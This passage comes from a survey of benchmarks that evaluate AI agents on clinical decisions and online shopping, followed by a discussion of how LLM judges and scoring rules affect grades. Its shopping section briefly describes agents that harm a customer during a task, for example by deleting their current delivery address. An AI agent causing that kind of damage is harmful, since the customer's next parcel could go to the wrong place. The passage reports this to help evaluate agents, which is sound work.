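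GPT-4o-mini's explanations also stayed fluent as its accuracy fell. On the vaguest versions, raters gave it 0.88 out of 1 for communication but 0.45 for diagnostic precision, so a reader could not tell from the writing how much to trust the diagnosis. Both models are small and out of date, and two of the four raters were still interns, so the method is more useful than the exact figures.

### Several rounds of treatment

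Doctors still have decisions to make after diagnosing a hospital patient. Suppose the woman receives heparin, a blood thinner, and five days later her platelet count has halved. Platelets help blood to clot, but in a rare reaction to heparin their number falls while the risk of new clots rises. If the doctors suspect this reaction, they have to stop the heparin and switch to a different blood thinner, a decision that a model won't make if it stops at the diagnosis.

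*ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows patients from admission to discharge, with a new examination, assessment and treatment plan at each stage. Its 5,804 English cases average 5.11 stages, and its 1,275 Chinese cases average 3.42. In the static version, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier steps. In the dynamic version, it continues from its own answers, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

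The main results come from the easier static version, where the best models still averaged just under 50% in English and 48% in Chinese. Models scored lowest on treatment plans. On the English cases, GPT-5-mini scored 13.2% on the first plan and 4.7% on later plans.

These figures look alarming, but the scoring method probably explains much of them. It breaks the model's plan and the recorded one into separate items and measures their overlap:

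$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{items in both plans}}{\text{items in either plan}}$$

If the hospital stopped the heparin and gave drug A, and the model recommends stopping it and giving an equally suitable drug B, the plans share one of the three items between them. The model scores 33% for a good treatment plan. Each sensible precaution it adds that the hospital didn't take lowers the score further.

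The human baseline comes from one medical student, who can't represent doctors in general. Hou and colleagues asked the student to answer 100 sampled cases, and report averages of 87.5% in English and 85.0% in Chinese. They also removed patients who died, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases in which the recorded treatment may have been wrong.

### Harmful actions and omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) grades each possible action by the harm it could do or prevent. Scoring by overlap with a hospital's plan, by contrast, counts a forgotten follow-up visit the same as a forgotten life-saving drug. The researchers, mostly from Stanford and Harvard, started from real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. They produced 100 cases in 10 specialties and 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice.

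Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean that a doctor should take the action, and 1 to 3 that a doctor should not. The ends of the scale mark severe potential harm, which counts 24 times as much as mild harm, while moderate harm counts 8 times as much. For the woman with the clot, the actions might look like this:

| Hypothetical action | Rating | Weight |
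|---|---|---|
| Start a blood thinner now | 9 | 24 |
| Scan the blood vessels in the lungs | 9 | 24 |
| Review her contraceptive pill | 8 | 8 |
| Arrange a follow-up visit | 7 | 1 |

A model that recommends everything except the blood thinner covers 33 of 57 points, so its *recall* is 0.58. Its *precision*, the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, is 1. The final score combines the two:

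$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.73$$

This test does catch the fourth hypothetical model, which found the clot but delayed treatment.

Wu and colleagues report results for 20 notable models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, mostly from tests in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The best system therefore reduced the risk by over 90% and the worst by only about a third. The clinical search tools had the lowest error rates.

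Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor would find an omission, such as a missing test, harder to notice than a questionable suggestion, because an incomplete answer can look just as trustworthy as a complete one. In one printed example of a questionable suggestion, a cancer patient had a severe reaction to an infusion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the next dose under precautions.

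The score probably overstates the rate of dangerous omissions. The automatic grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it, and many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle anyway. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe the selected cases and are not estimates of harm in practice.

The study also tested 101 US physicians, who each worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians often left out good advice from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's. Members of the public had the same difficulty picking up correct suggestions, so medical training doesn't remove it.

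The topic can matter as much as the model. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions from 0 to 4, where higher is worse. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts and Claude Opus averaged 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several other scenarios, so an average over all topics would hide such a gap.

### When experts disagree

Most of these scores depend on experts, who often disagree about the right step. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), pairs of clinicians agreed on 69% to 78% of their ratings, depending on the quality they were judging. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel rescored 30 cases. Agreement between the panels was calculated with two measures, on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.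 It was about 0.4 for the diagnosis but only 0.11 and 0.15 for the list of alternative diagnoses.

Wu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 95.5%, partly because they define agreement more loosely. They count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, although these range from mild to severe harm. To prevent one cautious physician from inflating the danger, an omission counts as severe only if all three physicians say so, and otherwise drops one level. If one of them had rated the blood thinner 8 instead of 9, its weight would fall from 24 to 8, and the score of the model that omitted it would rise from 0.73 to 0.89.

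*ER-Reason* (2025) uses script concordance questions based on real emergency notes. Two physicians answer each question separately, and a third settles their disagreements. This gives every question a single reference answer, but a model gets no credit for matching the overruled physician's answer. The panel method in the classic script concordance test preserves such disagreements but needs many more experts for each question.

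None of these rules can show that the majority is right. If nine experts overlook something and the tenth notices it, a model that also notices it will lose points. Nori and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using the published final diagnosis as the reference. That works for naming a disease, but not for deciding what to do before anyone knows the diagnosis. If the woman's scan finds no clot, giving her a blood thinner while she waited may still have been the right decision, and only experts can judge whether it was.

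## E-commerce: finding, choosing and buying products

Shopping tasks are easier to grade than medical ones in one respect, because a program can check whether an order stayed within budget and whether a coupon was valid, without a panel of experts. It is harder to check whether the product suits the customer, especially if the customer hasn't mentioned everything they want.

Shopping benchmarks differ mainly in how much the agent has to find out for itself. In the oldest ones, the question contains all the information the agent needs. In later ones, the agent has to find the product, work out preferences the customer hasn't mentioned, or find the best combination of products and coupons. When a benchmark uses the open web, even the researchers don't know every product that would be a good answer.

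### From shopping questions to simulated shops

Shopping MMLU (2024) tests models on shopping through questions and answers. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShoppingBench* that such collections mainly test concepts and separate skills, so they don't show whether a model can find the right product for a customer's request. For example, a model may know that a micro-USB plug doesn't fit a USB-C socket and still order the wrong cable because it never opened the product page.

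WebShop, which Princeton researchers released in 2022, puts an agent in a simulated shop, where it reads an instruction, searches, opens product pages and buys something. A program then compares the product's attributes with those in the instruction and gives partial credit. The *WebShop* page in Steel.dev's index of agent benchmarks lists 1.18 million Amazon products, 12,087 instructions, a human score of 82.1% and a top model score of about 75%. The agent has the complete request from the start, according to *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), so it only has to find the product.

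ShoppingBench is a larger sandbox with about 2.7 million products from the online marketplace Lazada. Its test set has 900 tasks of four kinds, and the agent has six tools, including a product search, a web search and a calculator for discounts. In 2025, GPT-4.1 had the best overall result of the 17 existing models tested, completing 48.2% of the tasks.

| Task | Tasks completed by GPT-4.1 | Average product match |
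|---|---|---|
| Find a product from its description | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| Work out a fact, then find a related product | 62.0% | 67.3% |
| Find one shop that sells several products | 46.4% | 79.2% |
| Combine products and vouchers within a budget | 30.4% | 72.8% |

The product match compares the agent's choice with a target product:

$$r = \frac{T + P + f}{2 + F}$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the titles are similar enough, $P$ is 1 if the price is in the right range, $F$ is the number of features the target has, and $f is the number of those features the chosen product shares. A task counts as completed only if every product has a match of 1. Some kinds of task add a condition, such as keeping the total price within the budget.

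In one task, a customer wants plain, casual men's sandals in size 43, on sale, in the colour "twist". GPT-4.1 found no such colour and recommended a black pair. If the title, the price and three of four features matched, $r$ would be 5/6, and the task would still count as failed. But "twist" comes from the seller's product data and isn't an ordinary colour name, so a human shop assistant would have asked what the customer meant. Mismatched or missing attributes were the largest group of errors in a sample of 60 failed runs.

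Automatic checks can also preserve mistakes in the reference answers. Another task asks for a general textbook on the subject Kunihiko Kodaira studied when he entered Kyoto Imperial University in 1922. The question is wrong, because Kodaira was born in 1915 and studied in Tokyo. The reference answer is physics. GPT-4.1 found that Kodaira was a mathematician and recommended a mathematics book, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues classify as a knowledge error.

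Qwen3-4B, a very small model, completed 18.0% of the ShoppingBench tasks at first. After training on GPT-4.1's successful runs on other tasks from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning, it completed 48.7%, slightly more than GPT-4.1. Some of the original difficulty probably came from unfamiliar tools and task formats, a problem a shop could fix by training its own agent.

### Comparing prices across four shops

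A customer looking for the lowest price usually visits more than one shop. Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) built *WebMall* to test this kind of shopping across four simulated electronics shops with different layouts and product categories. The 4,421 offers come from real shops' pages in an October 2024 web archive, so the same product can appear under different titles and at different prices.

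The 91 tasks include finding every offer for a particular processor, finding processors that fit a given motherboard, and buying the cheapest offer for a product. For search tasks, the agent submits the addresses of the product pages, and a program compares them with the full list of correct ones. A task counts as completed only if the two lists are identical. If four offers are correct and the agent submits three of them, its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%, but it hasn't completed the task. This strictness makes sense for price comparisons, because the missing offer could be the cheapest.

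Peeters and colleagues can grade this way only because they control all four shops and know every offer in them. They tested GPT-5.4 with several ways of viewing the pages. The table shows its best result for each group of tasks:

| Task group | Tasks completed by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Add given products to the cart or check out | 100% |
| Whole purchase, from search to payment | 75% |
| Search with exact requirements | 69% |
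| Search with vague requirements, substitutes or compatible parts | 64% |
| Find the cheapest suitable offer | 63% |

GPT-5.4 handled carts and checkout forms without difficulty once the product was identified, so most of its errors came from searching for and comparing products. The whole-purchase rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests this group has only eight tasks, so the 75% is a rough estimate.

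Both models did much better with a structured text version of each page than with screenshots alone. GPT-5.4 completed 54% of the cheapest-offer tasks with the text version, 63% when it also had a notepad for storing offers, and 37% with screenshots alone. Qwen 3.6 Plus completed almost nothing from screenshots because it kept clicking on elements that were no longer there. With the text version and the notepad, it matched GPT-5.4 on whole purchases and came within 10 percentage points of it on cheapest offers, at $0.12 per task compared with $0.56 for GPT-5.4.

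### Wishes the customer hasn't mentioned

WebMall's tasks can be vague, but the agent still receives the whole request at once. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) divides the customer's requirements among the request, a saved profile and answers to the agent's questions. The agent has to open the profile and ask the right ones, then recommend a single product from a catalogue of 3.7 million. It has at most 100 steps for each of the 662 tasks.

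One customer wants a wireless charger. Some of the requirements are:

| Where the agent can find it | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Request | Reviews say that it charges a phone standing up or lying down |
| Request, in indirect words | It has a micro-USB connector |
| Profile | It is black and works with smartphones |
| Answer to a question about ratings | Its average rating is at least 3.5 stars |
| Answer to a question about connections | It connects by USB |

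The request calls the micro-USB connector an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", so the agent has to work out which plug the customer means. Indirect requirements like this make a task much harder. The seven models tested averaged 51.8% on tasks with at most one such requirement and 27.2% on tasks with three or more.

The customer's replies come from a script. If a question contains a word such as "rating" or "stars", the script returns the matching reply, so every agent gets the same answer to the same question. An LLM playing the customer would recognise more phrasings but might answer differently each time. Du and colleagues checked 651 well-aimed questions and found that the script failed to recognise 24 of them, or 3.7%.

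An agent succeeds if it recommends the target product, or if an LLM judge finds that another product meets every criterion. Only 4.5% of successes depended on the judge, so its errors can't have changed the results much.

| Model | Correct product | Runs finished | Criteria met: request | Criteria met: profile | Criteria met: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 84.6% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
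| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 99.4% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 97.7% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 100.0% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a correct product most often, even though about 15% of its runs ended without a recommendation. In the runs it finished, it was right about 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. If a shop could get Claude to stop searching in time, the difference between the two models might be larger than the difference in their main scores.

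All the models did worse on requirements found in the profile or by asking questions than on those stated in the request, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that agents struggle to use such information. However, the criteria that depend on questions are a weak test of whether an agent asks good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 0.3 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asked 3.8, yet they met nearly the same share of these criteria, probably because the request often contains enough detail to identify the target product, which also meets all the unstated requirements. A stricter test could give two customers the same request but different unstated wishes, so that no single product would suit both.

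The charger task also asks for compatibility with the "2-COIN" operating system, which no real customer would request. Du and colleagues left such errors from the product data in place so that a program could still check them. They also note that all the tasks are in English and that most products are electronics-related, so the scores may not apply to shops that sell clothes or food.

Customers may also need advice when some facts are unknown. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) uses real shopping conversations and gives the model a fixed set of product records, with no way to search for more. In one of its 169 cases, the deadline for a gift has passed, everything has to fit in one bag, and nobody has said what is on the hospital's packing list. A good answer leaves out the gift and makes its advice depend on the list instead of guessing what is on it.

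Several products could suit such a customer, so Dai and colleagues grade the recommendation with rubrics instead of comparing it with a target. "Core" criteria cover what any acceptable answer must do, and "Excellence" criteria cover especially helpful comparisons, priorities and conditional advice. GPT-6.1 Sol met 95.9% of the Core criteria but only 29.6% of the Excellence criteria. Claude Opus 5 did best on Excellence, with 39.8%, and met 89.0% of the Core criteria.

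The models received the same general principles that the experts used to write the rubrics, so a shopping assistant without those instructions might do worse. The principles come from conversations that ended in a completed order, so the examples could not have included advice that persuaded a customer not to buy anything, which is sometimes the best advice.

### Baskets, budgets and coupons

When a customer needs several products, an agent can choose each one well and still put together a poor basket. Suppose a customer needs a keyboard, a mouse and a USB hub and wants to pay at most €65. The shop has two suitable versions of each:

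| Product | Cheaper version | Dearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | €40 | €44 |
| Mouse | €15 | €22 |
| USB hub | €20 | €24 |

Delivery is free. The customer has one coupon for 10% off any order and another for €20 off orders of at least €80, but can't combine them. Five of the eight possible baskets are enough to show the problem:

| Basket | Price of the goods | Better coupon | Final price |
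|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper version of everything | €75 | 10% off | €67.50 |
| Dearer keyboard only | €79 | 10% off | €71.10 |
| Dearer mouse only | €82 | €20 off | €62.00 |
| Dearer keyboard and hub | €83 | €20 off | €63.00 |
| Dearer version of everything | €90 | €20 off | €70.00 |

A basket of the cheapest products is over budget. The more expensive mouse adds €7 to the price of the goods but lowers the final price by €5.50, because the order then qualifies for the larger discount. An agent that picks the cheapest product at each step and checks the coupons only at the end will miss this saving.

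*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, tests agents on 291 such tasks, including buying phone accessories, group meals and party supplies. Each task comes with five or six coupons. The sandbox has 4.3 million ordinary products and about 341,000 items from takeaway restaurants and local shops, some of which charge delivery fees and set minimum orders.

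Li and colleagues work backwards to make sure that every task has a solution. An agent first finds a set of products that customers could order together. An LLM then designs coupons for the set, and a program calculates the lowest price and sets a budget around that price. Finally, the LLM writes the customer's request. Any set of products that meets the requirements can pass, not only the original one.

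A program reconstructs the order from the agent's answer and calculates the final price as

$$P(B,C) = S(B) - \sum_{c \in C} D_c + F(B)$$

where $B$ is the basket, $C$ the set of coupons, $S(B)$ the price of the goods, $D_c$ the discount from coupon $c$, and $F(B)$ the delivery fee. It then finds the permitted set of coupons that gives the lowest price for that basket. The agent has to match this price and stay within the budget.

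In the example above, both the €62 and the €63 basket would pass, because the program checks for the best coupons, not the cheapest basket. An agent that chose the more expensive mouse but used the 10% coupon would fail, because it would pay €73.80 instead of €62.

Budgets such as "around 300 yuan" are more debatable. For that request, the program would accept a total of 250 to 350 yuan and reject an otherwise suitable basket costing 240. Li and colleagues asked 35 people what they understood by such amounts, and the median answers allowed 17% less or 13% more. This supports the range, but some customers would be happy to pay less than its minimum.

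LLM judges assess the rest of the answer, checking that the products suit the request, that the explanation is clear and that the prices in it are correct. An agent completes a task only if it passes every check.

| Model | Products suit the request | Order, coupons and budget | Clear explanation | Correct prices | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 83.8% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 61.2% |
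| GLM-5.2, with reasoning | 75.3% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 90.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 77.7% | 73.9% | 92.1% | 94.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 64.9% | 28.5% | 93.1% | 70.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 76.6% | 75.9% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning had the best overall result, passing everything in 61.2% of tasks. This is close to the roughly 59% expected if its four kinds of failure were independent. On the same assumption, eliminating all its errors with orders, coupons and budgets would raise the result only to about 73%.

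Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have similar totals at the bottom of the table, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 often chose the wrong coupons. Claude handled the products and coupons about as well as it did with reasoning, but its explanations usually failed at least one of the five presentation criteria. A shop that displays the basket in its own layout could ignore most of the difference between Claude's results with and without reasoning.

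Agents had the most trouble with requirements that connect several products, such as whether an accessory fits the main device, and with coupons that cannot be combined. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because it helped build the baskets and wrote the coupons, requests and rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers, so GPT-5.5 did not grade its own, but this does not remove any advantage it gained from helping to create the tasks.

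### Products on the open web

Every benchmark with a fixed catalogue limits the possible answers. *AgenticShop* (2026) notes that general web-agent tests have moved from saved pages to sandboxes and then to live websites, while shopping tests have mostly stayed within predefined platforms.

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) lets agents search the whole web. Its 145 requests cover 558 scenarios, or situations in which the customer will use the product. The agent has to work out what each situation requires, for example that a rice cooker for a family of three or four should hold about three litres. Some requests come from experts, and others are LLM drafts that people checked.

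To prepare reference answers, the researchers collected possible products from web agents, experts and a similarity search, then checked them against the requirements. For one gaming mouse request, they collected 34 products, of which only three met every requirement. If an agent recommended four mice and two of them were among those three, its precision would be 50% and its recall 67%. The product-match score, F1, combines the two into 57%.

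A second score gives partial credit for each requirement that a recommended product meets. An LLM judge checks the written report for whether the agent recognised the customer's situations and gave factually correct, logical reasons for each product. Another 48 requests, a third of the total, contain a safety trap, such as a plan that would put a metal container in a microwave. To pass, the agent has to notice the danger and respond appropriately.

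| Who or what answered | Product match (F1) | Requirements met | Valid reasons | Safety traps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30.02% | 68.19% | 90.96% | 77.08% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 22.66% | 62.35% | 87.69% | 34.12% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 22.47% | 59.29% | 83.07% | 37.86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.76% | 52.08% | 91.73% | 35.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.82% | 57.12% | 87.98% | 28.33% |

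The two Deep Research systems, which search many web pages before writing a report, found more suitable products than the plain models with search tools. However, the reasons they gave were slightly less reliable than GPT-5.2's.

The 17.76% looks less alarming given that the experts scored only 30.02%. An open-web list can't include every suitable product, so a good recommendation that the researchers overlooked counts as wrong. They also removed questions that most of the tested agents had answered correctly, which lowered the models' scores. On the more forgiving measure, GPT-5.2 met 52% of the requirements and the experts met 68%, a proportionally smaller gap than on the product match.

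GPT-5.2 gave valid reasons about as often as the experts did, but it chose worse products. A customer therefore can't rely on a convincing explanation as a sign of a good recommendation.

An incomplete product list can't explain the difference in safety, where the experts passed 37 of the 48 traps and GPT-5.2 passed an average of 17. The ranking among the models is less certain, because GPT-5.2's result varied between runs with a standard deviation of about six points.

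GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are both several versions old, so these scores are poor evidence of what current agents can do. CARTBench has results for newer models, but those models choose from supplied products, so the results don't show how well current agents find products.

### Account settings and running a shop

*A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon-Bench, which covers tasks such as changing addresses, managing wish lists and setting up gift cards. Agents that can buy things can also do damage, and the benchmark grades safety as well as success.

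Suppose a customer asks two agents to replace an old delivery address. One can't find the right page and gives up, while the other deletes the customer's current address by mistake. Both would score zero on a test that only checks task completion, but only the second failure might send the next parcel to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents they tested struggled with complex requests and posed safety risks.

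*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba, August 2026) tests agents as sellers. Each agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns, and the main score is the value of its assets at the end of the year. The simulation hides the suppliers' costs and how much customers will buy, and about a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent.

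Fixed rules determine what customers buy and which offers suppliers accept. An LLM only puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so an agent can't talk a supplier into a price that the rules don't allow. *MerchantBench* (2026) also simulates a year of running a shop, but it has no price negotiations, according to Fan and colleagues.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models, with an average of 1,431,425 yuan at the end of the year, but ranked only 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both negotiating and avoiding fraud but made only a middling profit. A business owner might prefer Claude Opus 4.7 if a single bad supplier could ruin the company, a risk that average profit doesn't show. Four models went bankrupt in at least one run. Sixteen showed no clear sign of getting better prices over the year when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier.

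### Choosing between a sandbox and the open web

Sandboxes make comparisons fair. A developer can run last month's agent and this month's agent in the same shop, with the same products and prices, and attribute a large enough difference in results to the agent. Researchers also know the full contents of the shop, so they can check a claim such as "this is the cheapest offer", which nobody can verify with certainty on the open web.

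However, sandboxes leave out many difficulties of real shopping. ComboShoppingBench has no stock changes, delivery restrictions by address or actual payments. EComAgentBench agents call search functions and never handle a web page, so that benchmark would not have revealed the trouble Qwen 3.6 Plus had with screenshots in WebMall. Even WebMall's checkout is simpler than many real ones, so GPT-5.4's 100% checkout score doesn't guarantee that it could order from every real shop.

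Open-web tests include these difficulties, but they change over time. Products disappear and prices change, so the reference list goes out of date. Search results change too, which affects both the agent and ShoppingComp's LLM judge, which uses Google to check answers. If a new model scored 25% on ShoppingComp today, it would be unclear how much of the improvement over GPT-5.2 came from the model. A fair comparison would require running both models at the same time against an updated list.

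An agent may also fail a task it could otherwise have solved if a website blocks it from opening product pages. According to eWeek's *Amazon's AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping*, Amazon has blocked dozens of outside AI agents from its site. This is a real failure for a customer, since the agent hasn't bought anything, but it adds noise when researchers compare how well models choose products.

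The choice between a sandbox and live tests therefore depends on where the agent will be used. A retailer whose agent will work only in its own shop can build a sandbox from its own catalogue and lose little realism. A company that offers an assistant for the whole web also needs live tests, and should run all the candidates in the same week. It could first use a sandbox to rule out agents that make mistakes with coupons or budgets, since they are unlikely to do better in real shops.

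## How answers are graded and how far the grades can be trusted

A program can check most of an order in a simulated shop, but most of the finance and medical scores come from an LLM judge that applies a rubric. Both the judge and the rubric can be wrong. Even when both are right, the same verdicts can earn an answer most of the points or none, depending on the rule that converts them into a score.

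### One answer under five scoring rules

In the Udemy question from BigFinanceBench, the correct growth in recurring revenue is 1.74%. Suppose agent A finds all the right inputs and correctly calculates the $9.18 million increase, but then divides it by the new revenue of $536.38 million instead of the old $527.20 million and submits 1.71%. Agent B divides the new revenue by the old, gets 1.0174 and submits 1.74%. B's method is sound, but the rubric has a separate criterion for the $9.18 million increase, which B never states.

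| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0% | 100% |
| Share of the rubric's points | 69% | 91% |
| Share of criteria met, all counted equally | 89% | 89% |
| Share of points, but zero if the final figure is wrong | 0% | 91% |
| Every criterion required | 0% | 0% |

The point shares are based on the rubric's stated total of 32, but the nine weights in Wang and colleagues' table add up to 30, with 1 point for the increase. To reach 32, the increase would have to be worth 3 points. With a total of 30, A would get 67% and B 97%.

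Someone who needs only the growth rate would be right to reject A's answer. A developer who wants to know why the agent failed learns more from the 69%, which shows that everything before the last division was correct. The last rule is the hardest to defend here, because B gets zero under it for skipping a step its method didn't need.

The main score in Vals AI's Finance Agent v2 works like the fourth rule, with the essential facts called *dealbreakers*. Vals AI also reports an *all-pass* score, which uses the last rule.

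All-pass grading lowers scores by 11 to 13 points across the leaderboard compared with partial credit. The drop is about a fifth of the best model's score but nearly half of the weakest models' scores, so all-pass grading makes the leaders look further ahead in relative terms.

The choice of which checks are dealbreakers can matter more than the weights. The answer about Centene's customer rebates failed two checks and still scored 60, so neither can have been a dealbreaker. If either had been, the answer would have scored zero, even though it seems to be based on better information than the rubric.

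Strict pass rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. Finley and colleagues' healthcare rubrics have nearly 50 criteria, and an attempt must meet all of them. If a judge is right about each criterion 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a 50-criterion task will pass only 61% of the time. At 95% accuracy, that falls to 8%. Real errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous criteria, so fewer perfect answers would fail, but an all-pass score still requires a much more accurate judge than an average across criteria does.

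### Measuring agreement with experts

Researchers check a judge's accuracy by having experts grade some of the same answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the judge and the expert match. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when nearly every criterion is met, because a judge that marks every criterion as met will match the expert most of the time without evaluating the answers.

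*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says "met". A hypothetical judge and expert grade 100 criteria in each of two tests, with their disagreements split evenly in both directions:

| | Both say met | Both say not met | They disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
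|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 43 | 43 | 14 | 86% | 0.72 |
| Test 2 | 86 | 0 | 14 | 86% | −0.08 |

In the first test, each grader marks half of the criteria as met, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. In the second, each marks 93 as met, so chance alone would produce 87% agreement. The graders in the second test never agree on which criteria the answer fails, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

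This also happens with real experts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians check each criterion for problems. The physicians agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, but kappa was close to zero because nearly all of those were criteria they both considered fine, and they almost never flagged the same one.

An LLM judge's disagreement with experts should be compared with how much the experts disagree with one another. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, MedQADE, to measure both. It has 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use, each with a missing word or phrase. Five models filled the gaps, and physicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Ten physicians graded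 the same 200 questions, and nine LLM judges graded all 3,800.

| Comparison on the 200 shared questions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians with each other | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| One physician with the majority of the other nine | 88.3% | 0.71 |
| Best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with the majority of all ten | 87.8% | 0.69 |
| Weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, with the majority of all ten | 69.2% | 0.33 |

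The second row is the fair comparison for the best judge, because a majority vote removes individual graders' mistakes and almost any careful grader will agree with it more than with one other person. By that comparison, the best judge was about as reliable as a single physician. These answers were also short, and a long reply to a patient gives a judge more to misread.

Hisada and colleagues found something similar with longer replies. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts (kappa 0.51), and a review panel then settled their differences. All nine judge setups matched the settled verdicts better than the physicians had matched each other, scoring 0.80 to 0.85 compared with the physicians' 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. But the physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90 when their own verdicts were compared with the settled ones. Those scores are inflated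 because the physicians' verdicts helped to produce the settled ones, so a fair score for a physician probably lies between 0.76 and 0.90.

All nine setups also graded more strictly than the physicians. The mildest lowered the average score for a conversation by about 5 points, and the strictest, GPT-6.1 Sol, lowered it by 22 points. A model's score could therefore fall sharply just because the benchmark switched judges.

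Judges also rarely abstain from grading an answer. In MedQADE, the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and two of the most accurate never did. A benchmark score counts a judge's guesses the same as its well-founded verdicts, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were guesses.

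### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 to 0.97 for BigFinanceBench, far above any figure for physicians. This kappa measures how well two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed only on whether the final answer was correct. Both judges could see the reference answer, so for the Udemy question they mostly had to compare an agent's figure with the reference figure of 1.74%. The high kappa shows that this comparison is easy, but it doesn't measure how often a finance expert would accept the judges' verdicts.

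The judges differed more on the rubric. Claude scored GPT-5.5's answers 5.3 points higher than Gemini did, but its own answers only 1.9 points higher. GPT-5.5 would have ranked first with Claude as the only judge and third with Gemini. Averaging the two scores reduces each judge's influence, but Wang and colleagues say the results are not ground truth.

A judge's grades can also be repeatable but wrong. In an experiment in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), two small judges gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

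### Agreement on criteria and on whole answers

ShoppingComp, the open-web shopping benchmark, uses one judge for products and another for the written report. Both are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google search. Tou and colleagues compared their verdicts with people's:

| Judge | Agreement on single criteria | Agreement on whole questions |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 81% | 84% |
| Reports | 94.5% | 75.6% |

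The report judge is more accurate than the product judge on single criteria but less accurate on whole questions. Tou and colleagues attribute this to how the verdicts are combined. A product is unsuitable if it violates any requirement, so a disagreement about another requirement often doesn't change the result. For a report, one wrong verdict makes the whole result wrong.

Suppose a rice cooker must meet six criteria. A person finds that it fails three, and the judge finds only two of those failures. They agree on five of the six criteria, or 83%, and both conclude that the rice cooker is unsuitable. Now suppose a report must meet five criteria. The person finds that it meets all five, while the judge finds that it fails one. They agree on 80% of the criteria but reach opposite conclusions about the report.

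The drop is about as large as one would expect. If a judge is right on 94.5% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will get all of five criteria right about 75% of the time. The published scores for products and reasons are averages over single criteria, so the first column matters more for them. When Tou and colleagues repeated the grading with DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5, the scores changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

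### Judges that favour their own answers

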